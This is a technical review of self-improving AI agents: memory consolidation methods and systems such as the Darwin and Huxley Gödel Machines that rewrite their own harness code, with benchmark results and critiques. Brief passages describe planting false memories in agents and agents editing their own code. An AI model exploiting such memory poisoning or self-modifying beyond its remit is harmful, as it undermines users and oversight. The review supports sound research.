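The first mechanism is wrong grouping, where the model draws one lesson from tasks that have different solutions. In one run, it reduced 19 puzzles from six families to a single lesson: take the largest object as a frame, delete everything outside it, and hollow out the inside. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. Without memory, it solved the puzzle with eight lines of code. With the lesson in its context, it treated the objects it should have erased as frames and returned an empty grid. The model could tell the families apart given enough time. When it was free to keep examples unchanged, it collected clean examples of all six families, but only after 568 examples, whereas forced consolidation made it generalize after every eight.

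A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. Some ALFWorld chores require the agent to examine an object under a desk lamp. After 200 updates to one memory, 21 of its 38 lessons began with an instruction to always light the target with the lamp, though only 8 of the 48 test chores involved a lamp. The memory had also lost the useful lesson that the agent can cool or clean an object while holding it. In the shop, a memory could lose safe behaviour in the same way if "delete the old tables once the nightly export has stopped reading them" became "delete the old tables".

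A single lesson of this kind can noticeably lower an agent's performance. One workflow in a WebShop memory was to go to the next page if the first results didn't match, and to keep looking until a suitable item appeared. It included no criteria for a suitable item and no point at which to give up. Removing this workflow, one of eight, raised the number of perfect purchases out of 50 from 7 to 14 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 18 to 23 for GPT-5-mini. Both models had turned pages more than twice as often with the workflow in memory as without it.

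The third mechanism is overfitting, where a run of similar tasks produces a lesson that fits only those tasks. An ACE memory for ALFWorld contained an instruction to put a mug in the cabinet as soon as it was hot, although the same type of chore can end at a countertop, a shelf or the fridge. When the researchers gave a model puzzles from only one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

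Counting how often a lesson has helped is not a reliable way to identify bad ones. In a memory built with ExpeL, an earlier method in which lessons receive votes, the top entry had 99 votes. It began as specific advice on how to examine one object with another, but successive edits turned it into a recommendation to take actions that advance the current goal. The entry kept the votes for the old advice. ACE's counters could mislead in the same way if an edit changed an entry's meaning without resetting them.

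*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that learning through context is immune to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model trains on new ones, because it leaves the weights unchanged. This protects the weights but not the text of the memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also point out that the memories they studied failed mostly by accumulating confidently stated procedures that had never been right, rather than by losing information.

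### When lessons beat raw episodes

It is hard to turn logs of earlier runs into lessons that help an agent more than the raw logs do. In four repeats on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 51.6% of chores without memory and 91.1% with the raw logs. With lessons drawn from the same logs, it completed 75.3% using ACE, 69.1% using Agent Workflow Memory and 57.1% using Dynamic Cheatsheet.

But logs grow without limit, and at some point adding more stops helping. In another of the padding tests, the researchers raised the number of solved puzzles in the prompt from 400 to 1,200, which lengthened it from about 251,000 to 733,000 tokens. None of the three models did any better. A successor can search the logs and load only a few episodes, but then it sees only what those contain and has to work out any general pattern again each time.

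Good lessons can also outperform the logs. On AppWorld, the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 66 of 100 tasks without memory, 73 with the logs, and 76 with an ACE memory built with access to correct answers, a lead of only three tasks over the logs. With an ACE memory built without those answers, it completed 65. The logs were not entirely raw, because a model had written a prose summary of each run to save space. The comparison is therefore between summarizing each run once and merging lessons across many runs.

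*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains. With ACE, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 97.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 78.4% without memory. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, it scored 91.9%, compared with 66.9%. These results may be consistent with the decline that Zhang, Lin and colleagues found, since they also saw early gains. In their longer test on AppWorld, ACE's score fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5, so both the length of use and the model seem to matter a lot.

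The comparison by Zeng and colleagues also shows that a playbook leaves out information an agent needs to recall long interactions. On two tests of this kind of memory, ACE scored zero, while their own system, Hippocam, scored 88.7% and 71.7%.

### Slowing consolidation down and checking it

Hippocam combines lessons with the original record. It summarizes a piece of work when its purpose is complete, and normally consolidates older summaries only once enough have built up. The originals stay beneath each summary in a tree, so an agent can go down to the level of detail it needs. On ScienceWorld, however, Hippocam scored 81.9%, ten points below ACE.

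Other designs also keep the evidence behind a note available. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), consolidation changes the agent's notes but not its recorded history, so the agent can revisit an earlier conclusion. The system in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) links every stored tip to the runs it came from, so a person can check whether those runs support it.

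An agent's memory can be consolidated offline, when the agent isn't working on a task. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a review of ways to shorten memory, describes "sleep-time compute", in which a model processes stored material before anybody asks a question, so that later queries can share the results. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) proposes training a model for offline consolidation. Working offline leaves time to compare many episodes, but the resulting lessons can still be wrong.

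A separate check can catch some errors before they become permanent. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) adds a verifier that compares the memory before and after an update to check that the update covers the important new information, preserves what was already there, and adds nothing the evidence doesn't support. The system also uses these judgements to train the model that writes the updates. Compared with the strongest competing method on each type of error, it reduced omissions by 40.1%, corruption of existing entries by 79.1% and invented content by 50.0%.

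Letting the model decide when to consolidate is a weaker safeguard. In the puzzle experiments, models that could keep, delete or consolidate episodes mostly kept them, and they generally solved more puzzles than models that had to consolidate every time. Nearly all of that gain came from the raw episodes. When the model could read only its lessons, accuracy fell back to the level without memory or below. In ten-run comparisons, models that could choose were more accurate than models that had to consolidate in batches of one (49.0% against 43.2%), but less accurate in batches of eight (39.8% against 47.8%).

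Keeping the raw episodes doesn't help if they are already wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, cites evidence that biased judgements stored with past runs spread to later agents that share the memory, even when consolidation is perfect. It finds that no system it covers fully controls what may become permanent. *What to Keep, What to Forget* adds that attackers can plant false memories through ordinary queries, and that keeping the raw episodes offers little protection once an agent retrieves a planted memory.

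### A procedure for updating a memory

These results support a cautious routine, although nobody has yet tested all of it together:

1. Save every raw episode unchanged, outside the context, with its task type, its outcome and how the agent knew the outcome. A passing test is better evidence than the agent's own opinion. Let later sessions search these episodes directly.
2. Wait until there are enough episodes of one type to compare. Batches of 32 worked better than batches of 1 or 8 in the puzzle experiments, but the right number for other work is unknown. Don't mix refunds with database moves.
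3. Write new lessons from the raw episodes, in one pass if they fit, rather than from the old lessons. Give each lesson the conditions under which it applies and links to its sources. Replace an outdated lesson as a whole instead of rewording it again and again.
4. Run the same set of tasks with the new memory, with the old one, and with none. If the budget allows, add a run with a few raw episodes. Include variations on the tasks behind the lessons, to catch overfitting, and tasks of neighbouring types, to catch lessons that have lost their conditions.
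5. Adopt the new memory only if it beats both the old one and none. Check which tasks it made worse as well as the average, and keep the old version.

The tests have to be fairly large. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of a single score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

or about 7 percentage points, so a gain of 5 points on one run could easily be chance. Running 50 tasks four times with each of the three memories takes 600 runs. That would be absurd after every session, but it may be affordable once a month for a memory that hundreds of later sessions will read.

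## Letting an agent rewrite its own code

A bad edit to an agent's own code can leave the agent unable to edit anything, including the faulty line, while a bad lesson in its memory store makes it worse at some tasks. Systems that let an agent rewrite its harness therefore need a way to restore earlier versions.

The best-known of these systems is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It keeps an *archive*, a tree of all the versions made so far, and can build on any of them again. The archive starts with one deliberately plain coding agent, which has a tool for running shell commands and another that can view or overwrite only whole files. The foundation model stays the same throughout, so any improvement has to come from the harness.

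### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Each round produces one new agent, in five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, by a formula that favours high scores and few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, along with the hidden tests for that task and their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request that a programmer could work from.
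3. The parent carries out the request in a copy of its own code. The result is the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140, which makes 200.
5. Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent. The system discards the rest.

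The body of the paper describes the parent as analysing its own logs, but according to the appendix, o1 analyses them because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time. So the agent did not choose the changes it wrote. It also had no access to the rules for picking parents and keeping children.

Because o1 was given the hidden tests, it might have proposed changes that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of that.

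The requirement in step 5 is a low bar, but only 51.3% of the children in the SWE-bench run cleared it.

### Choosing the parent

For each agent $i$ in the archive, let $\alpha_i$ be its share of solved tasks and $n_i$ the number of its children that can still edit code. Its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i - \alpha_0)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},$$

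where $p_i$ is the probability that the system picks agent $i$. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda = 10$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$. The first factor rises steeply with the score: an agent that solves 30% of the tasks gets about two and a half times the weight of one that solves 20%. The second factor halves the weight when an agent has its first working child and cuts it to a third with the second.

Take the four versions of the shop's agent, where A gave rise to B, and B to C and D, and give them invented scores:

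| Version | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 4% |
| B | 50% | 2 | 0.167 | 29% |
| C | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 46% |
| D | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 21% |

B has the best score, but C is the most likely parent because nothing has been built on it yet. A also has a small chance of being chosen. Only an agent with a perfect score can't be chosen, since it has no failures left to learn from.

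### What the agent changed

Any programmer would have asked for some of these changes after using the starting agent for an hour. One let the file tool show a chosen range of lines. Another let it replace a single piece of text, so the agent no longer had to rewrite a whole file to fix one line.

Others changed the workflow. One early addition checked the agent's finished work and rejected it if it was empty or changed only test files. The harness then reset the project, added a note to the prompt about what went wrong, and tried again, for up to three attempts in total. Later versions made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

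The published code for that inspection recognizes a test file only if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or if its name ends in `_test.py`. This works for Django and Sphinx, which supply all of the first 60 tasks. Astropy, which supplies 22 of the 140 later tasks, keeps its test files deeper in the folder tree, so the check as first written would accept them as source code. The request to o1 was for improvements that work on any project, but the first 60 tasks would not have exposed a change that failed on other projects.

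### The scores, then and now

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. Both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The second benchmark was Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The agents ran on o3-mini, a cheaper model from OpenAI, for this benchmark. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225 tasks.

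The starting agent did equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy. But the system had used those tasks to choose the winner, which favours agents that were lucky or whose changes happened to suit those particular tasks. The gain was 24 points on the subset and 16.5 on the full set, so nearly a third of it did not carry over. Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times and averaged 40.7% on the subset, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The search therefore reliably reaches that level on the tasks it uses to choose a winner, but all three runs have the same bias.

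Neither score would stand out today. The best result on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI no longer reports scores on the benchmark, for two reasons. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every frontier model they tested could also reproduce the official fix or exact wording of some tasks from memory. On Polyglot, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.9% for a later agent in the same family.

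All four tasks that OpenAI uses to illustrate memorization are among the 200 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's test set. This makes the final agent's 50.0% score a weaker measure of programming skill. The comparison with the starting agent's 20.0% is less affected, because both agents called the same model and could benefit from whatever it had memorized.

### What the archive and the changing improver contributed

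Zhang and colleagues also ran weakened versions of the system. One kept no archive and always built on the latest agent that could still edit code. In another, the starting agent made every change, so the improver never got better. A third kept the archive but always built on the best-scoring agent.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
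| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because one poor change made every later improvement harder. Returning to the best agent each time raised scores by about 17 points on SWE-bench and 16 on Polyglot. Building on other agents as well added another 10 and 8. Most of the archive's benefit therefore came from being able to return to an earlier agent, though exploring lower-scoring agents also helped.

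The winning SWE-bench agent shows how exploring can help. Its ancestors at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their own parents, so a system that always built on the best agent would have passed over both and never reached this winner. Some of each dip may have been noise, since a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, but noise is also a reason not to abandon a version after one bad result. Later systems go further and judge a version partly by its descendants.

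With the fixed improver, scores were 11 points lower on SWE-bench and 10 lower on Polyglot than with the full system. It did well in the early rounds, but then its gains tapered off. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at reprogramming itself, the central assumption of their design. The result fits that reading, but the two systems did not have equal budgets. A SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run with the fixed improver or without the archive cost about $10,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, and only 32.5% of the children in those two weaker systems could still edit code, so much of the extra money probably went on testing the full system's additional working children. Only the full system was run more than once, so the smaller gaps in the table are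 uncertain.

### Whether the changes work with other models

If a rewritten harness only made up for the quirks of one model, it would be worth little once a new model came out. Zhang and colleagues therefore swapped the model without changing the code:

| Harness evolved on | Model used in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
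| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper concludes that the improvements generalize across models. That holds for the SWE-bench harness, but with the Polyglot harness the two Claude models each solved only about three more tasks out of 225. Both had already scored more than twice as high as o3-mini before the change, so the evolved code may mostly have fixed problems that only o3-mini had.

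The harnesses also transferred between benchmarks. The one evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the harness evolved on Polyglot itself. The harness evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. Evolving on SWE-bench, where the tasks are repairs to real projects, seems to have produced more general improvements.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the starting harness. A tool that could only overwrite whole files limited both models, and the newer one had more to gain from removing it. How much an agent improves in these experiments therefore depends a good deal on how poor its starting harness was.

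### Always building on the best version

SICA, the system described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), uses a simpler rule. It also stores every version with its results, but in each round the best version so far reviews the archive, proposes an improvement and implements it in its own code. This is a form of hill climbing, which the third weakened system in the ablation table imitates.

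"Best" includes speed and price. With $p$ the share of the task solved, the score for a task is

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\!\left(1, \tfrac{\text{cost}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\!\left(1, \tfrac{\text{time}}{300\text{ s}}\right)\right),$$

and the system halves it if the agent runs into the five-minute limit. An agent that fails after one minute and $1 gets $0.225 + 0.2 = 0.425$. An agent that has the right answer when the time runs out, at a cost of $8, gets half of 0.55, or 0.275. By this measure, a quick failure can beat a slow success.

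On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SICA went from 17% to 53% in 14 rounds, and a fifteenth scored 51%. The run cost about $7,000. The score fell from 44% to 27% in round 13, but the next round recovered by starting again from the best version. Robeyns and colleagues caution that the five-minute limit probably held down the early scores, and that much of the initial gain came from faster file editing. SICA's gain therefore can't be compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%. It is fairer to compare the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50% with the 39.7% that hill climbing reached in Zhang and colleagues' own experiment.

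Robeyns and colleagues also report that early ideas steered later ones in their system. A run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to produce variations on it, even though failed versions stayed in the archive as warnings.

In a separate run on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the system improved little. The o3-mini model alone scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science, while the agent built around it averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the harness added reasoning steps that interrupted the model's own reasoning.

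### Tools made for one task and thrown away

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the long search. Its agent starts each task with only a command line and a harness of about 100 lines. The prompt allows the agent to write its own tools as small scripts, and after every step it gets a reminder to consider whether a new tool would help. The tools last only until the task ends.

This is not self-improvement by Ren and colleagues' definition, because nothing durable changes and no successor inherits anything. That makes it a useful comparison. The Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept many of the agent's tools. One edits files and warns if the text to be replaced isn't there, whereas the standard command `sed` reports success and changes nothing. The agent has to reinvent such a tool for each task. Other tools would clutter any archive. For a bug in library software, for example,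 the agent wrote a script that displays catalogue records in a rare format.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could write tools, its score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and the average cost per task rose from $0.56 to $0.68. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained a little over 3 points. On a sample of 50 tasks, Claude's gain looked much larger, from 62% to 76%. Most of that gain came from the repeated question, since the score was 64% with the instructions in the prompt alone.

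The method needs a strong model. GPT-5-Nano's score on the same 50 tasks fell from 44% to 14% because the model did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

Xia and colleagues also report that their Live-SWE-agent beats the self-rewriting agents on a shared set of 60 tasks. It scored 65.0%, against 50.0% for SICA, 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that picks parents by their descendants' results. They took those three figures from earlier work rather than rerunning the systems. The lead over the Huxley-Gödel Machine is 39 tasks against 34, which could easily be luck. The comparison does establish a saving in preparation, since Live-SWE-agent needed none, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine took 512 hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that the 56.7% also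 came from a different model than the 50.0% in Zhang and colleagues' own paper, so those two scores can't be compared directly.

### Comparing attempts before proposing a change

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows o1 one agent's failure on one task, which leaves many possible explanations. Suppose the task depends on five parts of the harness, one of which is faulty. A guess from that failure alone has a one in five chance of being right. If the same agent also fails a second task that uses only two of those parts, and both failures have the same cause, the chance rises to one in two.

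The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of selecting parents but changes the evidence used for each rewrite. An agent may still work from a single failure, but it may also compare its own runs on two tasks, or compare its run on one task with that of an agent from another lineage. If the other agent succeeded where it failed, the agent looks for what the other did differently and writes its own version of that behaviour. The system never copies code from one lineage into another. It tends to test agents on tasks that some other agent has already failed, so that such comparisons are possible.

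Liu and colleagues compared this with the Huxley-Gödel Machine itself. Both started from the same agent and ran on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 200 test runs and 24 rewrites each. Afterwards, they tried the finished harnesses on other models and benchmarks:

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
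| SWE-bench harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench harness with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot harness on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot harness on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Mendel version leads in every row. Its 5-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is only three tasks, but its lead on Polyglot is about nine. Its harness scored 93.3% on the full Polyglot benchmark, so it avoided the Darwin Gödel Machine's drop from the subset to the full set. The 96.9% came from running the same harness on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By contrast, the harness that Huxley evolved on Polyglot did slightly worse than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs to real projects.

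It is less clear how much each kind of comparison contributes. On Polyglot, removing the comparison between tasks lowered the score from 93.2% to 79.7%, and removing the comparison between lineages lowered it to 74.6%. The second score is below the 77.9% of the Huxley version, which makes neither comparison. Either comparing tasks doesn't help by itself, or two runs of much the same system can differ by several points through luck. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

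## Judging a version by its descendants as well as by its own score

The version of an agent that scores best today may not lead to the best later versions, since its code may be too tangled to improve further. *Metaproductivity* is a version's ability to produce better later versions. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, call the gap between a version's score and its metaproductivity the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch". The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA don't measure metaproductivity. They favour high-scoring parents, on the assumption that an agent that does well on its tasks is also a good starting point for further changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a parent by its descendants' results as well as its own.

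### The best agent a clade is likely to produce

Their central quantity is *clade-metaproductivity*, or CMP: the expected score of the best agent in a version's clade when the search ends. For a version $a$ in an archive $T$,

$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(T, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in C(T_B,\, a)} U(a')\right].$$

$T_B$ is the archive once the budget $B$ has run out, $C(T_B, a)$ is the clade of $a$ in that archive, and $U(a')$ is the true share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves. The average runs over all the ways the search might go if the system changes $a$ next. If the best agent in the clade is equally likely to end up solving 50% or 70% of the tasks, the CMP of $a$ is 60%. The formula assumes that the system can recognize the best agent. If it can't, the score of the agent it would select replaces the maximum.

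The symbol $\pi$ stands for the system's rule for choosing what to change and test. A version's CMP depends on that rule because a promising version is worth little if the search never returns to it.

Wang and colleagues also define a global version that counts the best agent anywhere in the archive, which can differ from CMP. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, an agent may learn from the record of an agent in another lineage, but the child belongs only to the first agent's clade, so the other lineage gets no credit in CMP for its help.

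### What a perfect estimate would achieve

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, an oracle for CMP could replace the search for proofs. An oracle here is an imaginary source that always supplies the true value. The argument goes as follows:

1. The machine holds one parent and one newly made child, and knows how many changes it has left.
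2. It keeps one of the two and makes a new child from it.
3. It can never go back to anything older, so the agent it ends up with must be either the one it kept or a descendant of that one.
4. The CMP of each candidate is therefore the expected final score if the machine keeps that candidate.
5. The machine asks the oracle for both values and keeps the candidate with the higher one. In a tie it keeps the parent.

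A machine that always takes the option with the highest expected final score is optimal, and the proofs were supposed to guarantee this optimality. Because CMP also depends on later choices, the oracle's values must be the CMP values for a machine that keeps choosing this way.

The result rests on four main assumptions, some more realistic than others. One is that only the final agent matters. This suits a developer who runs a search over the weekend and uses only the winner, but not a shop whose agent handles refunds while it is changing. If a version loses orders in the second week, no later version can make up for the harm. Schmidhuber's original formula would have counted that loss.

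The theorem also requires repeatable trials: an agent's expected result on a task can't depend on when it runs or what happened before. A coding benchmark comes close to meeting this requirement because it restores the files before every attempt. Trials aren't repeatable if they use a live database or if the agent has a memory store, since the agent may do better on a task because it has seen a similar one.

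The assumption that proofs use none of the budget simplifies the problem most, because the simplified machine already knows how good every agent is and never has to test one. In a real search, testing uses a large part of the budget. The final assumption is that each change uses exactly one unit of the budget. This is tolerable for these systems, since Liu and colleagues found that different kinds of changes used similar numbers of tokens on average.

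The theorem is a good reason to aim for CMP, but its guarantee doesn't cover estimates of CMP, so it sets no limit on how much worse the final agent could be if the estimates are slightly wrong.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine's procedure

The system can't see future descendants, so it uses the ones it has. Its estimate is the number of tests passed by a version and all its descendants, divided by the number of tests they took:

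$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{S_C(a)}{S_C(a) + F_C(a)},$$

where $S_C$ and $F_C$ are the passes and failures in the clade. This is an average of past results, whereas true CMP is the expected best of future ones. The system narrows the gap by testing strong agents more often. Suppose a clade contains one agent that passed 32 of 40 tests and three that each passed 1 of 5. The average of the four agents' scores is 35%, but the clade has passed 35 of 55 tests, or 64%, because most of the tests went to the best agent.

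The Darwin Gödel Machine always tests a new child on a batch of tasks straight away. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after every step whether to make a new agent or run one more test:

1. Let $N$ be the number of tests so far and $m$ the number of agents. If $N^{0.6} \geq m$, the system makes a new agent. Otherwise it tests an existing one.
2. To choose a parent, it draws a random number for each agent from the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(\tau(1 + S_C),\ \tau(1 + F_C))$. The agent with the highest number makes a changed copy of itself.
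3. To choose an agent to test, it does the same with each agent's own passes and failures. The winner attempts one new task, and the result counts for that agent and all its ancestors.
4. When the budget runs out, the system returns the agent that it can most safely believe to be good, judged by its own results.

Choosing by random draws in this way is a standard method called Thompson sampling. A Beta distribution describes which true success rates are plausible after a given number of passes and failures. It is wide after a few tests and narrow after many, so an agent with few results still has a chance of a high draw. The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by what remains. It starts at 1 and grows as the budget is spent, which makes the choices less random.

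With 800 tests, the rule in step 1 allows about 55 agents, at an average of 15 tests each, whereas giving every agent 60 tests would allow only 13. Fewer tests provide less evidence about each agent, so step 4 cautiously compares a low percentile of each agent's distribution rather than the average. If it uses the first percentile, an agent that passed 45 of 60 tests ranks above one that passed 9 of 10, because the first agent's true pass rate is very probably above 60%, while the same level of confidence only puts the second's above 53%.

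### Choosing between two parents

Suppose the shop's developers have two candidate parents, P and Q. P has passed 6 of 10 tests and its two children 5 and 4. Q has passed only 4 of 10, but both its children have passed 7. With $\tau = 1$, the distributions are:

| Version | Own result | Distribution | Clade result | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 of 10 | Beta(7, 5), mean 58% | 15 of 30 | Beta(16, 16), mean 50% |
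| Q | 4 of 10 | Beta(5, 7), mean 42% | 18 of 30 | Beta(19, 13), mean 59% |

A greedy rule that looks only at the parents' own scores picks P. The clade rule modestly favours Q, which gets a higher draw than P about 78% of the time. When only a tenth of the budget is left, $\tau$ is 10 and Q wins about 99% of the time, because the system acts as if it were more certain even though the evidence hasn't changed.

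In a real search, the four children are also candidates, and the most likely choice is one of Q's children. A greedy rule that considered every agent would also pick one of Q's children, since 7 of 10 is the best score in the archive. The two rules therefore agree more often than comparing P and Q alone suggests. They differ mainly when the system must decide whether to return to an ancestor, and which one.

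The example also shows a limit of the clade rule, which couldn't distinguish P from Q until their children had been tested. For an agent without children, the clade estimate is just its own score.

### How well the estimate predicts later success

Wang and colleagues checked their estimate against finished searches. Across all versions in an archive, they calculated how strongly each system's measure of a version correlated with the best score among that version's descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, the measure was the version's own score. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it was the clade estimate, excluding the version's own tests and the whole branch that contained the best descendant. They left these out so that the estimate would not include part of the result it was meant to predict.

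| Measure, and the archive it came from | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | Unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score, Darwin | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade estimate, Huxley | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

In the weighted columns, versions count for more when their estimates are based on more tests. A correlation of 0.778 would account for about 61% of the variation in later success, compared with 8% for 0.285 and 20% for 0.444.

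The clade estimate leads in every column, which supports the idea. But without weighting, its lead over SICA's measure on SWE-bench Verified shrinks from 0.33 to 0.07. Each method's figure also comes from a different archive, and the archive affects the result, since SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use the same measure here but get 0.444 and 0.285.

The Huxley archive may also make the clade estimate look better than it is. The system gives more children to clades with high estimates, and the best score among many lightly tested agents tends to be high by luck. If every agent had a 50% chance of solving each task and was tested on ten, the best score would average 59% among two agents and 74% among ten, so larger clades would seem more successful even though all the agents were equally good. Calculating both measures on the same archives would make the comparison fairer.

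### Final scores, running time and transfer

All three systems started from the same agent and had a limit of 800 tests. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 made the changes and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, two sizes of the open model Qwen3-Coder split these roles the same way.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
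| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

These scores mean that Huxley solved 34 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, Darwin 32 and SICA 30. With so few tasks, a lead of two could easily be luck. The Polyglot results are just as close, with 18, 16 and 15 tasks solved out of 59. SICA also had a handicap on SWE-bench Verified, because its prompts repeatedly grew too long for the model after 360 tests.

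The saving in computer time is far too large to be noise of this kind. But all three systems had the same allowance of tests, so the clade rule can't have saved time by needing fewer tests. Much of the saving probably comes from scheduling. Because the Huxley-Gödel Machine separates making agents from testing them, a processor that finishes one job can start another without waiting for the others to finish. A designer could give a greedy system the same scheduler.

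When tests run in parallel, agents finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones, so the first results make a new agent look better than it is. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks before their success rates fell, but the bias was barely visible after 50 tests.

In a larger run with 8,000 tests, the system worked on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%, a substantial gain of 41 tasks. Because the system chose the winner on those same tasks, Wang and colleagues checked for overfitting by testing the winner on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. On the 207 that were not in SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, or 11 tasks. The gain on the 93 shared tasks was proportionally no larger, so the agent doesn't seem to have memorized quirks of the tasks it trained on. However, a gain of 11 tasks out of 207 is only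 slightly more than one standard error if one treats the two results as independent.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes its evolved agent as reaching human level, based on a comparison with SWE-agent, the best human-designed agent with officially checked results on SWE-bench Lite in September 2025. With GPT-5 mini in both harnesses, the evolved agent solved 83 of the 207 unseen tasks and SWE-agent solved 82. With GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 101, while SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 100. In the paper's October 2025 version, the evolved agent had solved 99 of the same tasks, one fewer than SWE-agent. These results are good evidence that the two harnesses perform about equally well, but not that either is better.

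The large gain on Polyglot in Liu and colleagues' rerun is firmer evidence that the system improves agents. But they compared the system with their own Mendel version, which uses the same clade rule, so the rerun can't show whether that rule beats a greedy one. Testing that would require an experiment that changes only the rule for choosing parents and repeats each search several times.

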